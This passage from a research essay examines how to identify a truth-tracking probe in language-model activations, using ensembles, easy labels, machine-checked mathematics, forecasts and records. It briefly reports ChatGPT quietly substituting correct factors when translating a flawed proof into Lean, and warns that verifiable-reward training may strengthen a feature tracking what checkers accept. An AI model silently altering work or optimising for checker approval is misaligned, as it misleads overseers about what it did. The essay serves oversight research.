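a_k = exp((A_k − 0.5)/0.1) / Σ_j exp((A_j − 0.5)/0.1)

A probe that scores 0.95 gets about 90 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. But if it is the only good probe among 128, it has just 41 percent of the total weight, and the rest goes to probes that perform at chance. Among 256 probes, its share falls to 26 percent.

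A weighted sum of linear probes is also just another linear probe, since

Σ_k a_k (w_k · x) = (Σ_k a_k w_k) · x

Each combination therefore produces a new direction that may not resemble any candidate. Starting from random directions is a further limitation. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, even the best combination of 128 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about √(128/4096), or 0.18, to any particular direction. With 256 random directions, it rises to 0.25. Probes with such low similarity can still be accurate, as the earlier experiments with CCS showed, but they could easily miss a weak truth feature. Principal components are a better starting list because they follow the directions along which the contrast pairs differ.

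A third approach was to train a single probe on both kinds of data by minimizing a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on the easy ones.

The researchers used labels from the hard tasks in two places. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified arithmetic problems, and for methods trained without labels, they chose whichever orientation of the direction scored better. Both choices slightly inflate the results.

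#### Arithmetic with a professor's opinion

The first task used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. In the modified version, the prompt added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. A probe that only tracked the professor's answer would be right half the time.

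Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. The professor's opinion seems to have been salient in itself, since most methods lost under five points when one solution had extra punctuation and under two when the tense changed. Ensembles did not fix the problem. Neither did a different way of normalizing the activations, designed to suppress such features, when the researchers tried it with CCS and the first principal component.

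#### Political statements and offensive comments

LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking website, with labels for whether each is accurate and whether it leans left or right. In the version used here, the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The ensembles' result is the most encouraging one for the proposal, although a probe's predictions can match accuracy better than leaning and still often be wrong.

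This result did not carry over to Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every probe method, including those ensembles, predicted whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was sexually explicit. The only method that avoided this problem repeatedly prompted the model to label examples, adding its labels to the next prompt each time.

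It is worth asking why the easy labels didn't help more. A pure political-leaning feature should do badly on number comparisons, which have no politics, so the labels ought to rule it out. The trouble may be that the candidates are mixtures. Suppose a direction gives each statement the score

s = τ + 3ℓ

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and ℓ is +1 for left-leaning statements and −1 for right-leaning ones. On number comparisons ℓ plays no part, so the direction separates true from false perfectly and earns the highest possible weight. On political statements the second term always outweighs the first, and the same direction sorts statements by their politics. More number comparisons would never reveal this.

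Accuracy and leaning disagree on about half of the statements in LIAR, so fact-check labels for five random statements would usually show when a probe follows leaning. Canavan and colleagues excluded such labels because they wanted to imitate tasks for which nobody can supply them.

#### Lopsided data and questions with no answer

The search for truth-like features can also fail before anyone chooses among them. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the "True" versions are true and all the "False" versions are false, so subtracting the group averages removes truth along with the wording. Both CCS and the first principal component did get much worse when trained only on correct arithmetic solutions. The same argument should apply to training only on incorrect solutions, but both methods then did as well as usual or better, which the researchers call surprising.

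A more realistic test was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were 99 or 100 percent safe. Only a probe trained solely on the number comparisons scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. That is remarkable transfer from labels about numbers, but the same method reached only 0.67 with the smaller model. The safe and malicious sequences also differed in ways unrelated to malice. A weaker model had helped write 58 percent of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones.

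Canavan and colleagues also mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good probe would give the opinions middling scores. No method without access to the right answers reached 60 percent on a measure where 50 percent means a method is as confident about opinions as about arithmetic. The self-labeling prompt method classified every politically liberal opinion as correct.

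The researchers concluded that ensembles and easy labels help only partly, and that earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic because they used convenient datasets. They also worry that where nobody knows the answers, a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

These blended ensembles are only indirect evidence about the narrower plan of eliminating distinct candidates, but the mixing problem would hurt that plan too. If every candidate that represents truth also represents something more salient, labels cannot select one that represents truth alone.

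### Training on the labels or checking with them

Someone with a few trusted labels and a consistency test can use either one to find a probe and the other to check it. When Christiano discussed Burns's work, he wasn't sure which order was better. He thought adding labels to the search would make it more likely to work, but if a probe performed well only with the help of the labels, he would assume it had overfitted to them.

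Results differ on whether labels are more useful for training or for choosing among finished models. Locatello and colleagues got better representations by adding 100 labels to the training than by using labels only to choose. Lee and colleagues found that choosing with four labels beat training with 128. The results probably differ because the first stage left less to learn in the second study. There, DivDis had already produced a good classifier, so the labels only had to identify it. In Locatello and colleagues' study, even the best of the 36 models could still improve, and 100 images with several labeled properties each contain far more information than the 5.2 bits that a choice among 36 models can use.

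Choosing among a few candidate features makes it easier to tell whether the result is any good than training a probe does. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any 100 labels perfectly, so a perfect score on its training labels is no evidence that it works. If people use 100 labels to choose among eight worthless candidates that each guess independently, the best will typically match only about 57, so they can see that the list has failed. Choosing also limits the damage from mistaken labels, because people can only pick a feature that the search has already found.

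The opposite order is to train a probe on labels and then check its consistency. The check needs no labels, so it works even on questions that nobody can answer. It could expose a probe that starts giving "Yes" and "No" the same verdict when the questions get hard. However, the human-belief feature passes this check as easily as the truth feature does. The check can also reject an accurate probe, as it would have done in some of Roger's experiments.

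Where the labels come from seems to matter more than the order. It makes sense to save the scarce labels from the questions of interest for choosing and checking, since they can reveal a wrong candidate directly. Little is lost by training on labels from easier questions, which are plentiful but can't show how a probe behaves on hard ones. Training on the number comparisons produced the best detector of malicious commands, and in the experiments on quirky models, supervised probes trained on easy questions beat CCS.

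Researchers could combine both approaches by using easy labels to help build the list, grouping the candidates by disagreement, and using ten or twenty hard labels to make the final choice. LIAR already has the fact-checks needed for such an experiment, and its political-leaning feature is a known rival that the hard labels should rule out.

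## Questions that are hard to answer but easy to check

The most useful labels would come from questions that people cannot answer. People can still get such labels in mathematics and computing, where checking an answer can take a tiny fraction of the work of finding it. Someone who could not have found the answer can still confirm that it is right without relying on the model that produced it.

### Solving and checking

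The number 829,348,951 is the product of two primes. To find them by hand, we could divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, but none would divide it evenly until the thousandth prime, 7,919. Given the pair 7,919 and 104,729, anyone can check the product with a single multiplication, and a computer can confirm almost instantly that both are prime.

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a formula makes every clause true. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)" is true when a and c are true and b is false, which we can check by reading through the three clauses. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to search, but checking a proposed solution involves only one of them. Computer scientists call the successful assignment a witness, or certificate.

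A "yes" answer can be much easier to confirm than a "no". Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could add up the distances to check its length. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

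Tests of computer programs have the opposite bias. If the expected output is right, one failed test shows that the program is wrong, but a thousand passed tests don't show that it works on untested inputs.

| Question | What the computer checks | Does it settle "yes"? | Does it settle "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this number have a prime factor ending in 7? | that the proposed factors are prime and give the right product | yes | yes |
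| Can this formula be satisfied? | a proposed assignment | yes | no; that takes a proof, possibly a very long one |
| Is this program correct? | its output on test inputs | no | yes |
| Is this theorem true? | each step of a formal proof | yes | yes, with a proof of the opposite |

Theorems are usually checked with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses Lean to mark attempts at unsolved problems and describes the procedure in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A separate program compares the model's submission with a trusted statement of the problem and accepts the submission only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's core checker. The label can therefore be trusted even if the model under examination wrote the proof.

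But the label applies only to the formal statement. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares an OpenAI paper on the equations of fluid motion with the Lean code released alongside it. One inequality in the OpenAI paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Lean has therefore not certified the paper's inequality, so it would provide a trusted label for a question based on the Lean theorem but not for one based on the paper's version.

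### Making labels that nobody could have thought out

One of two ways to get such labels is to have a computer check answers proposed by a model or anyone else. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems does this. Nobody knows a solution to any of them, but each comes with a program that can check a proposed one. If the program accepts an answer, a mathematician confirms it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). This method produces labels only where somebody has already found an answer.

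Alternatively, someone can start with the answer and build the question around it. For example, they can multiply two primes and ask about the factors of the product. Because the answer is already known, labeling takes no extra work, and a computer can produce millions of these questions. It can also balance the "yes" and "no" answers, which is difficult when a checker can confirm only one of them.

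However, a question built from its answer may reveal the answer. Suppose we choose a hidden assignment for a satisfiability problem and then write random three-variable clauses, keeping only those the assignment satisfies. There are eight ways to place the "nots" in a clause, and the assignment rules out one. Each variable's form, with or without a "not", agrees with its hidden value in four of the remaining seven, or 57 percent of the time instead of 50. In a long formula, someone could recover much of the assignment by counting how often each variable appears with a "not". A probe might likewise detect this imbalance instead of whether the formula has a solution.

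### One question for three candidates

Suppose the question is "Does the smaller prime factor of 829,348,951 end in 7 or 9?" The answer is yes, because the smaller factor is 7,919. The number's last digit doesn't help, because when a product of two primes ends in 1, the smaller prime can end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Someone who can't factor the number should therefore consider "yes" and "no" about equally likely.

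The table compares the truth feature with a feature for unaided human belief and one for what a checker would accept. The probabilities of "yes" are invented for a model that can factor nine-digit numbers but not numbers much larger than that.

| Number | Truth | Unaided human belief | What a checker would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 (13 × 17) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 829,348,951 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
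| the product of two 300-digit primes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

People can factor 221, so a label for it barely separates the candidates. For the nine-digit number, the label favors truth over unaided belief by 1.9 to 1, as the label for Tórshavn does. For the largest number, whoever multiplied the primes knows the right label, but it doesn't help choose among the candidates because the model hasn't computed the answer. The checker feature doesn't contain the answer either, because a checker would need the factors to give a definite verdict and a feature can contain only what the model has computed.

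In all three rows, the checker feature gives the same answer as truth, so these labels do nothing to separate the two.

### The window

A useful question must therefore be too hard for people to answer unaided, but the model's activations must encode the answer when someone reads them.

We can put a number on the model's side of the window. Suppose the unaided-belief feature always gives 0.5, and the truth feature gives the right answer a probability of m on a fraction m of the questions, and 1 − m on the rest. Each label then provides on average

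m log₂(m / 0.5) + (1 − m) log₂((1 − m) / 0.5) = 1 − H(m) bits

in favor of truth, where H is the binary entropy. At m = 0.95 this is 0.71 bits, so about 14 labels provide an average of ten bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1. At m = 0.8 it takes 36 labels, and at m = 0.6 about 340. At m = 0.5 no number is enough. Since built questions are free, even a model that is right only 60 percent of the time is good enough, as long as its knowledge shows up in the activations.

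It matters when people read a model's activations, because recent models work out much of an answer by writing long chains of reasoning first. Just after a model reads a nine-digit number, its activations may not represent the number's factors, but they may do so after the model has written a page of trial division. If people read the activations too early, they will conclude that no candidate feature tracks the correct answer.

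If researchers read the features after the model has reasoned through a question, the text already contains a conclusion. A feature for "what the preceding text concludes" will then match truth whenever the reasoning succeeded. Researchers could separate this feature from the truth feature by using questions built from their answers. They could keep the model's reasoning but replace its last line with a false factorization. If the model notices the error, the truth feature should score the new conclusion as false, while the other feature should score it as true. This test needs no human judgment of the altered text, because whoever changed the line knows it is false.

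A problem can also stop being useful for probing once someone publishes a solution, because later models can learn it as part of what informed people believe. When Epoch AI updated its Erdős page on October 29, 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, earlier than any of the solutions. Researchers using such problems for probing would have to check the dates in the same way.

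### How far the window moved in 2026

Two years earlier, almost no mathematics questions fell in this window. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of its open problems says that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. The hardest tier of FrontierMath's main benchmark has problems written for leading experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* report gives GPT-5 Pro a score of 13 percent on it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 claims 98 percent for that model. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable.

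On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that, unlike the previous problems, were still unsolved. Each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours to spend on it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. All five solutions have machine-checked proofs. By October 29, 17 of the problems had been solved by any person or model, many of them in a large release by OpenAI.

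That release, on October 6, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and each result took an average of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro's standard. Counting each family as one success, the model succeeded about once for every eleven problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. The failures would also help anyone probing the model, because they show the limits of what it can solve.

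Most of the release had no formal proof at first. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 percent. Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's blog commentary *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

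More claims followed in October and November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) covers several of them, as do two reports from the Czech technology site Root.cz, *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* and *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The table shows which of the year's results have formal proofs.

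| Result | Announced | Formal proof | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems (GPT-6 Astra) | September 1 | yes | nothing about the statements themselves |
| Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion (OpenAI) | September 8 | yes | the written proof, which differs from the Lean version |
| 372 families of results (OpenAI) | October 6 | 127 at release | the other 245 at release |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | October 26 | yes, for a slightly weaker bound that is still sufficient | the written proof, under expert review |
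| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | October 26 | none published | the whole claim; OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof |
| VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI and Anthropic, separately) | November 23 | yes, from both | the written proofs; no full human review on record |

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, and writes that the Lean community has verified it.

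When choosing between candidate features, how surprising an answer is matters more than how famous the question is. Most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a feature that tracks informed belief would have got it right. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is much more useful. It holds that no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems with three variables per clause in less than exponential time in the worst case. Researchers had long assumed it was true, and hundreds of papers relied on it. In a model trained before October 26, the informed-belief feature should therefore give "true", while the machine-checked label is "false". If the model has worked out the answer, the truth feature will match the label. There may be more such cases, since several mathematicians said that some answers in the October release contradicted what experts believed.

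These labels are hard for outside researchers to use, because the model that solved the problems is unreleased and only OpenAI can read its activations. The models they can examine may not encode the answers, so the truth feature in those models could be as wrong about the hypothesis as the experts were. Built questions are more practical for these researchers, who can adjust the difficulty to each model.

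### A person holding the checker's output

An obvious objection is that checkable labels only replace one human-belief feature with a better one. Imagine a person who has a computer and reports whatever its checks establish. On every checkable question this person gives the true answer, so by the zero-bit argument the labels can't separate a feature for this person's beliefs from the truth feature. Elsewhere, the person falls back on ordinary judgment. Writing T(x) for the truth feature's answer to question x and B(x) for that of ordinary human belief, the rival is

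R(x) = T(x) if a checker can settle x, and B(x) otherwise.

It survives any number of factoring questions, and it is wrong exactly where people are wrong and have no way to check.

One possible objection is that a model would have no reason to compute something so contrived. To predict what the person with the computer would report about a new number, the model has to factor the number itself, because it has no access to the checker's output. It would also need a rule for switching to human opinion when no check exists, and a preference for simple features should count against that extra rule.

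But a model may learn the rule from ordinary training text. People who write about the factors of large numbers nearly always have software, while no program can settle the causes of a war for those who write about them. A model that tracks "what a competent author would write" would therefore follow the computer in mathematics and human judgment in history, without a separate mechanism for switching between them. This rival looks quite likely in models trained on human text.

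Surprising results can remove part of this ambiguity. Competent authors writing in early 2026 believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis even though they had computers, so its refutation counts against a feature that tracks what such authors would write. The remaining alternative is a feature that tracks the beliefs of someone who has the output of checks that nobody had yet run. It is harder to see why a model would represent that person's beliefs separately from the truth.

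Cases where a check goes wrong can rule out a cruder rival to the truth feature, one that tracks whatever the checker accepts. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without saying so, and the code passed. Anyone who knows school algebra can label the statement "this argument is valid" as false, but a feature that tracks the checker's verdict on the translated proof would mark it as true.

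Programs that pass a weak set of tests but fail a better one work in the same way. These cases don't rule out a feature that tracks the judgment of the careful person in the objection, because that person would look at the argument as well as the verdict. Such a feature differs from truth only on questions without a checker, so labels from a checker can't distinguish the two.

### From mathematics to history, strategy and ethics

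So whether the choice carries over to such questions depends on how the model organizes its knowledge. If it uses one truth feature for every subject, a choice made on factoring will also hold for history. If it uses a feature like R, that choice will fail on history questions, and testing it on mathematics won't reveal the problem.

Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization give some reason for optimism. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. Training on easy questions recovered 70 to 100 percent of the performance gap between a method without labels and training on hard questions, a measure like the one used in the experiments on quirky models. Easy questions sometimes worked better than hard ones as training data when labels for the hard ones were noisier or more expensive, which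 supports using a few clean labels from easier material. The benefit started to shrink when the hard questions were much harder than the easy ones.

These results provide little evidence about the step from mathematics to ethics. The researchers needed correct answers to score the hard questions, so they could use only datasets that people had labeled reliably, and on such data human belief and truth nearly always match. They also couldn't rule out that the models had memorized some of the hard answers during earlier training. Finally, the experiments varied the difficulty of the questions, whereas a feature chosen using factoring questions has to work when the subject changes.

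The evidence is mixed on whether checkable labels help in a new subject. Probes for arithmetic worked poorly on other tasks, but labels about numbers helped the larger of two models detect malicious commands. Checkable labels can therefore be useful in subjects very different from the one they were collected in, but nobody should rely on this without testing it in the new subject.

Developers also use checkers to train models, rewarding a model when its program passes the tests or its final answer is correct. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If it also made a model better at history, that would show that history shares some skills with the subjects used in training, but not which feature in the activations tracks truth in all of them. Such training could even strengthen the wrong candidate, a feature that tracks what a checker will accept, because computing that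 directly helps the model earn reward.

The October release may show how uneven the results can be. Its best proofs settle problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", and one mathematician couldn't understand a manuscript about one of his favorite problems. No program checks whether an explanation is clear. This is weak evidence about verifiable rewards, because outsiders can't examine the unreleased model or trace the poor writing to its training. In the same commentary on the Riemann hypothesis, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the new methods to extend to anything that people can definitely test, which excludes the questions at issue here.

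People can at least test a feature chosen on mathematics in other checkable subjects before relying on it in the ones they care about. In strategy, for example, computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, including wins that take hundreds of moves and that no grandmaster could find. A feature chosen on factoring should also be right about these positions if the model knows the answers. People could then test it on the behavior of computer programs, and later on geography or chemistry, where trusted labels come from records and measurements.

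The strength of such a series depends on how many subjects it covers, since a million factoring questions still test only one. As with random labels, 14 randomly chosen subjects would usually be enough to expose a wrong candidate that fails in a fifth of all subjects. But nobody can draw the subjects at random, because only those with trusted answers are available, and a feature like R fails in exactly the subjects that lack them. Requiring candidates to pass in all 14 subjects would rule out many that work only in mathematics, but it would not rule out R.

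The three subjects also differ in whether their questions have correct answers and what it would take to check them. A question about history usually has an answer, even if every record of it is lost. A question about strategy may concern what would have happened under a policy that nobody tried, so a checker would need a reliable simulation of the world. In ethics, people disagree about whether there are correct answers. If there are none, the truth feature should give moral claims intermediate scores. Even if a candidate does well on prime numbers, confidently sorting moral claims into true and false would then show that it tracks something other than truth.

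## Predictions that resolve later, records and new experiments

No program can check a claim about next year's election, so a feature that follows a checker where one exists and human opinion elsewhere will follow human opinion on that claim. The election will show whether that opinion was right. In subjects far from mathematics, events can therefore supply labels that nobody had when the search found its candidates. New experiments can do the same, as can existing records of facts that people can't judge from a text, such as who wrote it.

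### Fixing the answers in advance

Someone who has already seen the outcomes can make almost any candidate win by changing a cut-off or dropping awkward questions. To prevent this, people can follow a strict order:

1. Freeze the model, the candidate features and the rule that turns each feature's score into a probability.
2. Write questions that name the source that will settle them and the date.
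3. Record the probability that each feature gives to each answer, and keep a dated copy that nobody can alter.
4. Wait for the event, run the experiment or look up the record.
5. Take the probability that each feature gave to each actual outcome, and multiply these to get the feature's total score.

The ratio between two features' scores then changes the odds between them, just as the ratio for a single label does.

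Forecasting tournaments already work much like this. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared AI bots with ten of its professional forecasters on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions, so it makes sense to start with at least a tenth more questions than are needed to choose among the features.

### What an uncertain outcome is worth

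Suppose the truth feature gives 70 percent to one answer and the human-belief feature gives it 50 percent. Suppose also that 70 percent is right, meaning that such answers turn out correct seven times in ten. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of truth by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each incorrect one multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The average gain per question is

0.7 ln(1.4) + 0.3 ln(0.6) = 0.082 nats

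or 0.12 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so reaching them takes about 36 independent questions on average.

With 36 questions, though, the odds will fall short of 20 to 1 about half the time, and about 9 percent of the time they will favor human belief. People would need about 95 questions to have a 90 percent chance of reaching 20 to 1.

The number also depends heavily on how far apart the two features are. In this table, the truth feature's probability is always the right one.

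| Truth feature | Human-belief feature | Average gain (nats) | Questions for 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 8 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 36 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 149 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.022 | 139 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.006 | 532 |

The last two rows are probably closer to what we should expect with a well-informed rival, since experts seldom have no idea at all.

An overconfident truth feature can score worse than a less informative rival. If it assigns 99 percent probability to answers that are right 70 percent of the time, its log score is on average 0.70 nats per question worse than that of a rival that always assigns 50 percent. After five questions, the likelihood ratio would typically favor the rival by 32 to 1. People should therefore rescale every candidate's probabilities in the same way before comparing them, using a separate set of questions with known outcomes.

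A feature can also score well by tracking how such questions usually resolve. In the Metaculus tournament, 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A feature that always gave "yes" a probability of 33 percent would score 0.059 nats per question better than one that always gave 50 percent. That is almost three quarters of the truth feature's gain in the first example. Asking which of two outcomes will happen, with their order chosen at random, removes this advantage.

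### Delay, leaks and shared surprises

Waiting for outcomes is slow but often tolerable. ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with expert human forecasters, puts a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, early results usually take about ten days, by which time at least 225 of the questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics, have resolved.

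Researchers can avoid the wait by asking an older model about events since its training ended, but the answers are then more likely to leak. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested a model with a cutoff of June 1, 2024, on comparisons that each included at least one research idea published after that date. Their system could search only for related papers published before the cutoff. Questions about events that haven't happened yet are safer because, as Epoch AI points out, an outcome that nobody knows can't be in the training data.

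Other people's forecasts can leak into prompts too. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects the probability that traders give to an event. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* warns that entrants can submit the current price instead of making their own forecast. If a prompt contains that price, a probe may just pick up the price. A feature that represents informed human belief would then score well against the outcomes, which should help to rule that feature out.

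Correlated questions are a less obvious problem. Suppose n questions come in groups of m, and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation ρ. A standard approximation treats them as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 36 questions in groups of six and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about ten. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

Grouping by topic may not be enough if a whole field moves in an unexpected direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics) that year. These failures may all be a single correlated mistake, in which case thirty-six questions about AI progress could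 provide little more evidence than one.

### Whether models know more than informed people

Scoring features against later outcomes shows which one predicts better, so it can identify the truth feature only if the model contains knowledge that informed people lack. If the truth feature and the feature for what informed people believe predict equally well, their average scores will be close even when their individual forecasts differ.

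#### Forecasts of public events

Forecasting seems to be near that point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier ForecastBench report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had an average squared error of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, too high to reject equal accuracy.

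Failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality. The superforecasters also last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute covers the time since then with a statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

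The Metaculus tournament included a live team of human professionals. Its score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between two forecasts, which is the measure of evidence used above in different units. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. If we treat all the questions as yes-or-no, that lead is 0.0125 nats per question, and reaching 20-to-1 odds in favor of the professionals would take about 240 questions. In the second quarter of 2025 they led by 20.03 points per question, so about 15 questions would have been enough.

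Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs finished second and fifth.

Prediction markets are a harder test, because a price combines the opinions of many informed people. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters beat that price. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

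Some developers make money on these markets. Hindustan Times describes one who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, and luck probably plays a part in any result picked from the top of such a list. There is therefore still little evidence that a truth feature would outperform a feature for well-informed belief on public events.

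Even a clear win would be hard to connect to a feature in one model's activations, because Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a forecasting company, argues that the main advantage of such systems is how much research they can do in half an hour. One of them read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. A probe applied before the search could not have found that information. Researchers would have to put the search results in the prompt before reading the activations.

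#### Results of experiments

Wen, Si and colleagues found a larger advantage over people in predicting the results of AI research. They took pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with the paper search. This system was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs.

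The study compared the system with people on 45 pairs from research on language, with five researchers voting on each pair. The system got 64.4 percent right and the researchers 48.9 percent, a difference of only seven pairs. The best researcher on each topic reached 60 percent, but the study used the same 45 pairs to decide who was best. On unpublished projects, whose results could not have leaked, the system was right 63.6 percent of the time, but that test was also small, with 35 ideas.

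GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 percent before fine-tuning, even with the paper search. It may have had relevant knowledge that it didn't use, or it may have learned to predict research from the 6,000 outcomes. If it learned from the outcomes, no search of the original model's activations would have found that knowledge. The scoring makes it harder to tell which happened, because an answer counted only if the model gave it with the two ideas in both orders. A model that guessed separately each time would be right on 25 percent of pairs, so the original model could have had some real knowledge and still scored 51.9 percent because its answers changed with the order.

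In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), smaller fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models on a similar task. The outcomes came from public leaderboards, which may contain errors, and covered only research on language.

In the neuroscience benchmark BrainBench, test-takers see two versions of an abstract from a recent issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, one with an altered finding, and pick the original. A language model's answer is the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models beat the experts and were right more often when the two versions differed more in perplexity.

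Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and predictability can be a good guide to a result even if nothing in the model represents the result as true. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, which the paper takes as a sign that language models are general pattern learners. The correct answer on BrainBench is also the version the journal printed, so a feature for "what neuroscientists would publish" would get the same score as truth, even on findings that later turn out to be wrong.

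#### Facts in a record

Records let us test a model on questions people can't answer reliably, without waiting for an outcome. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. The labels came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five human judges, working from the text alone, were right on about 60 percent of the test pairs.

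The researchers' method, Internal Coherence Maximization, never used the bloggers' labels. It looks for a set of labels that fit together, using the score

U = α · Σ_i log P(label i | text i and all the other labelled texts) − contradictions

where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The method starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tuned or prompted the model with the finished labels.

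The model scored 79.7 percent on the blog posts, almost the same as the 80.5 percent it scored with the correct labels. This is some of the best evidence that a search without labels can do better than human judgment. It also shows how records could help choose between features. Suppose the truth feature is right on 80 percent of pairs, a feature for "what readers would guess" is right on 60 percent, and their errors are independent. They would then disagree on 44 of 100 pairs, and the truth feature would be right on 32 of those. If both relied on the same stereotypes about how men and women write, they would disagree less often.

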